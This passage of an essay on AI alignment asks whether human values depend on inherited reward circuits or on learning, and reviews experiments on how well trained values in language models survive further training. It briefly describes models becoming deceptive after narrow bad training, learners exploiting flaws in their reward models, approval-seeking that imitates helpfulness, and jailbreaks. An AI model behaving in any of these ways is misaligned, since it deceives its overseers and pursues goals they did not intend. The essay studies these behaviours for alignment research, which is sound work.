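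Miller also argued that if genes set up the rewards before birth and experience does the rest, heritability should fall as children grow, whereas for intelligence and prosocial behaviour it rises. Some heritable values, such as sexual preferences, don't appear until puberty. Pope answered that the reward circuits operate throughout life. He compared people with artificial agents that learn from reward, which act at random at first, whatever their reward function is, and come to act in line with it only through training. Byrnes imagined a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas attractive to her. Because she has a sheltered childhood, this inherited leaning has no effect until she meets such ideas as an adult. Byrnes also thinks the inborn rewards themselves change with age, as when sex drive increases at puberty.

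Miller's prediction was therefore mistaken, because learning from inherited rewards should make heritability rise. But the evidence for a rise is less consistent for values than for intelligence, as the German results on authoritarianism show.

The dispute about the cortex is harder to settle. Miller cited brain-scanning studies in which the connections between cortical regions were heritable, which he took to contradict the claim that the cortex starts out random. Pope and Byrnes replied that they meant random in its local details. An engineer who sets up an image-recognition network decides which layers connect and how widely the starting values vary, but the network still can't recognise a cat until it has been trained. Neither denies that genes influence the large-scale layout, as Miller's evidence shows. But scans of that layout can't show whether the fine connections contain inborn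 information about, say, cheats or rivals, so their main disagreement with Miller is unresolved.

Pope added that the genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, so most of the information in an adult brain must come from learning. At two bits per pair, that is about 750 megabytes. One reader objected that a short program can produce a very large and orderly output. Miller argued that genes also rely on regularities in the world. Lungs, he pointed out, need certain gases to grow normally, but they don't learn their shape from the air. Pope's arithmetic limits the amount of inborn detail but not its importance, because a few thousand well-placed connections could shape a person's values more than trillions of others.

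Miller's answer to Turner is less convincing. He said that if genes couldn't specify a complex adult trait without scanning it, evolution could never have produced a spine or a retina. But Turner was describing a limit on how inborn circuits can connect to learned concepts, which form in different places depending on experience. Miller's examples don't involve learned concepts, and a spine forms in the same place in every body.

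Miller also counted local culture as part of the shared environment, which he said typically had negligible effects. Another reader rightly objected that twin studies nearly always take place within one culture, so they can't detect effects that the culture has on everyone in it. Even within a culture, the average that Polderman and colleagues found suggests that "negligible" is too strong for social values. The reader who objected about culture also pointed out that people's surroundings are partly heritable. If surroundings shape values, as shard theory requires, values should be heritable too.

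### What trained networks may lack

Even if people learn their values, they may learn them from rewards that AI systems don't have. Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, develops this idea in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out largely random, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify the steering subsystem in detail, and it produces basic rewards, such as pleasure in eating when hungry. Byrnes thinks some of these rewards underlie compassion, friendship and the sense of fairness.

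In Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains how such fixed circuits might respond to learned concepts. He feels ashamed if he makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, though no inborn circuit could recognise a scientist. To explain this, Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem. Babies, for example, laugh when they sense a little danger but are basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor learns which situations lead to laughter and gradually extends the reaction to jokes and awkward moments. A learned concept can thus become linked to an inborn reaction without the genes having to locate the concept.

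Some of the biological evidence fits Byrnes's account. A 2023 study found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect specialised inborn circuits. Researchers have also identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase sociability on reunion, and Byrnes cites similar rodent studies in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, so even a tiny brain can have many separate training signals. But a mouse's discomfort at being alone is very different from a person's objection to unfairness. Nobody has confirmed the details of Thought Assessors either, and Marblestone thinks doing so would take very large brain-mapping projects.

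Byrnes has since tried to specify the human drives. *Social drives 1* traces compassion, spite and much status-seeking to one circuit with four kinds of reward, including a "Sympathy Reward" and an "Approval Reward". When readers of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* asked whether an approval reward would be enough to align an AI, Byrnes said he had strong concerns but no proof that it would fail. In the same discussion, he said that sociopaths are basically people in whom the sympathy and approval rewards are weak.

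If that is true, sociopaths are a kind of natural experiment. They grow up with the same language and much the same moral teaching as everyone else, but don't develop the usual concern for others. The adoption study by Hyde and colleagues is consistent with this, since toddlers with more antisocial birth mothers were more callous even though adoptive parents raised them. But the two rewards are still hypothetical, and a child can be callous for other reasons.

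Large language models don't have a steering subsystem of this kind. In pretraining, their first and longest stage of training, they learn to predict text, and developers add rewards later. Byrnes doesn't expect such models to reach general intelligence. He thinks developers will end up with something closer to the brain, which would need its own equivalent of inborn rewards. Marblestone concedes that if language models turn out to be enough, this account of the brain has little to offer AI safety. That concession matters a good deal because language models have kept improving without any such design.

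Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, gives inherited rewards a smaller role and thinks people take most of their values from their culture, mainly through language. Inborn rewards dominate when someone is hungry or in danger, but a comfortable person deciding how to live gets little guidance from them and tends to fall back on what their culture says people should do. A network trained on human text learns from similar material, so it should form similar concepts of honesty and kindness.

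If Millidge is right, step 2 of the argument is largely true, but learned values are less durable than step 4 requires. He thinks that no part of the brain protects a fixed set of goals, and that people often change their values after a conversation, a book or a move to a new group. Repetition alone can be enough, because when people keep hearing an idea alongside things they already approve of, some of the approval spreads to the idea. Millidge considers this weakness inevitable in any system that keeps learning from what it hears and rarely gets direct rewards.

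Pope argues that human learning is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is. Pessimists often point out that evolution selected people for reproduction and still produced people who don't care about spreading their genes. Pope replies that evolution could change only genes, which build the learning process that shapes what people think. Gradient descent changes a network's own connections, much as learning changes a person's brain. There are also billions of people to study but only one history of human evolution. In 2022 Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight in predicting how training shapes an AI's values, and evolution about 4%. He later shifted much of the weight to experiments on AI systems.

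He also argues that human values don't simply follow reward. If pressing a button gave people the greatest possible pleasure but killed someone they loved, most would refuse to press it. He expects such attachments to survive large gains in ability, so someone who loves dogs wouldn't exterminate them after becoming very powerful. This is plausible, but the button example doesn't show whether the refusal comes from learning or from inherited mechanisms. People may find the thought of the death unbearable because it sets off an inborn reaction.

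Pope's comparison with gradient descent supports step 3 much better than step 2. A person's values depend on a learning process, reward circuits and experience, while an AI's depend on a learning process, a reward function and training data. Gradient descent may be a fair match for the human learning process, but that doesn't make the rewards match. Byrnes points out that developers, unlike parents, can set rewards directly, but this helps only if they know which rewards to choose.

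*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* raises a separate doubt about step 4. Training favours simple solutions, which helps abilities carry over to new problems. For example, the simplest way to get thousands of sums right is to learn arithmetic, which also works on new sums. Good behaviour in training is a weaker guide to behaviour in new situations, because many simple goals could produce it. A system that wants to help people and one that wants their approval may act alike until helping people requires doing something they dislike.

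### Learning kindness from human text

A natural reply to Byrnes is that language models benefit indirectly from the drives humans inherit. Those drives affected nearly everything people wrote in the training text, from condolence letters to arguments about who deserves a larger share. A network that predicts this text well has to represent what people care about. It may then behave much as a caring person would, without any circuit that makes distress unpleasant.

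This reply makes a strong case that a model can acquire the right concepts, which Millidge considers the easiest part of alignment, but a much weaker case that the model will act on them. The same text also contains torturers, swindlers and flatterers, and a good predictor has to represent them too. Later training makes some of these characters more likely than others. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it deceptive or harmful in unrelated conversations. A person who starts cutting corners at work may also become less honest elsewhere, but seeing an injured child will usually still upset them.

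Text also covers only situations people have been in, and nobody has written from experience about being far more capable than the rest of humanity. If Byrnes is right, a kind person in that position would still have reward circuits responding to other people's suffering. A model would have to extrapolate from examples of people with ordinary abilities, and it might not do so in the way we would like.

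### How well trained values last

A mechanism that maintains values needn't be inherited. In 2024 Frieda Rong and Max Kleiman-Weiner simulated a learner whose caregiver rewarded it for certain behaviour and then left. Ordinary learners gradually lost the behaviour. Others had used the caregiver's feedback to train an internal model of the rewards, which continued to reward them after the caregiver left. These learners kept the behaviour and extended it to new tasks. If the internal model was incomplete, however, a learner could exploit its errors, earning internal reward without doing what the caregiver wanted. The simulations were small, and the designers had built in the capacity to form such a model, but the learners still acquired the model itself from feedback.

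More recent experiments test whether language models keep their values through further training, which is the main way those values could change permanently, since a deployed model's connections normally stay fixed. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 examples of programming. Before this second round of training, the model scored 60.2% on 30 English questions about the treatment of animals. Afterward, the helpfulness copy scored 35.7% and the programming copy scored 65.2%, which wasn't significantly different from the 60.2% baseline.

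Nothing in the helpfulness examples was meant to discourage compassion, so harmless-looking training can weaken a value as a side effect. Seawell and colleagues conclude that training on programming preserves values much better. That holds for learning from examples, but less clearly for reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. After reinforcement learning, the programming copy scored 30.3% on a larger, multilingual set of questions and the helpfulness copy 15.4%. The original model's results on those questions work out at about 44%, so both copies lost a good deal. Every model compared had trained on the compassion texts, so it's also unclear how much of the lost compassion came from those texts and how much the model already had.

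Values may last longer if training instils them earlier. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) partly supports this. It gave some models the desired values from the start of pretraining, then trained all the models on 60,000 samples of educational chemistry material. Every model's scores on tests of values fell, but the models given the values from the start still scored higher than the others. The early start gave no clear protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. For one kind of jailbreak, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%.

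When the researchers mixed 3,000 of the original safety samples into the chemistry material, the jailbreak success rate fell back to about 2% and the scores for values largely recovered. This mixing, known as replay, may do for a network roughly what lifelong inborn rewards do for a person, since both keep reinforcing old values while the learner takes in new things. If so, developers can partly make up for a network's lack of inherited machinery, as long as they keep using replay.

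OpenAI's experiment with a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of its earlier reasoning models, gives a reason not to rely on early documents alone. The effect of stories about misbehaving AI tended to disappear after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, even on tests that resembled the stories. On one broader benchmark, the model trained on these stories even behaved better than the one trained on stories about well-behaved AI. But OpenAI introduced the stories after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't contradict the evidence for starting earlier.

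Reinforcement learning can also strengthen values directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They then trained the model to give bad medical advice, and did the same to a version that had not been through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

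| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after rewards for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became worse at medicine, as intended, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the model that had been rewarded for good traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in this comparison. The other model had no reinforcement learning, so a large amount of any kind might have protected it just as well.

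In another comparison, they trained a model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness instead of good traits. It did no better than the baseline on any of ten representative tests of alignment and health, whereas rewarding good traits significantly improved results on seven. The gains therefore depended on which answers earned rewards, not just on exposure to morally difficult conversations. This favours Byrnes's emphasis on rewards, though the model had already learned its moral concepts from text, as Millidge would expect.

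In all these experiments, values learned through gradient descent partly lasted and partly faded. None tests step 4 directly, because none made a model far more intelligent while doing nothing to maintain its values. OpenAI's released models improved on tests of good traits between o3 and GPT-5.5, but the company also trained each new model to behave well.

### What the twin estimates add

Moderate heritability (A) hardly favours either side. Suppose studies had a 90% chance of finding a heritability of about 0.40 if inherited machinery sustains human values, and an 85% chance if learning does. That finding would leave someone who began with even odds about 51% confident in inherited machinery. The 90% and 85% are invented, but the true probabilities can't be far apart if genes can act through rewards and learning settings.

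Heritability is a little more useful as a warning about AI training. If it arises partly because people differ slightly in their inborn rewards, then slight differences in reward can produce noticeably different adults, and an AI system's rewards differ from any human's by much more. The genetic contribution to the stability of adult personality is somewhat better evidence for the role of inheritance, because it concerns how values last and not just how people differ. But some of that contribution may come through the friends and jobs people choose.

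Small shared-environment estimates (C) fit both the view that inborn rewards lead children from different homes to similar values and the more optimistic view of training, that learning gives similar results even when the lessons vary. Neither side can rule out a third explanation, which is that nearly all the homes in these studies taught the same basic morality in the same culture. The estimates also aren't always small, with American party affiliation being one exception. Even an estimate of zero would offer little reassurance about AI training, because it differs from a human childhood far more than one ordinary home differs from another.

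The large non-shared environment component (E) is awkward for both sides of the argument. Identical twins who grow up together have nearly the same genes, home and culture, yet their values differ by more than measurement error can explain. Inherited machinery evidently doesn't fix how much a particular person cares about power or tradition, and learning doesn't reliably produce the same values even when the inborn rewards are nearly identical and the lessons very similar. The closest parallel in AI is training the same network twice from different random starting points. Twins usually differ within limits, though. A woman who cares less about strangers than her identical sister will rarely care about nobody at all, and a twin study can't show what keeps both sisters within that range.
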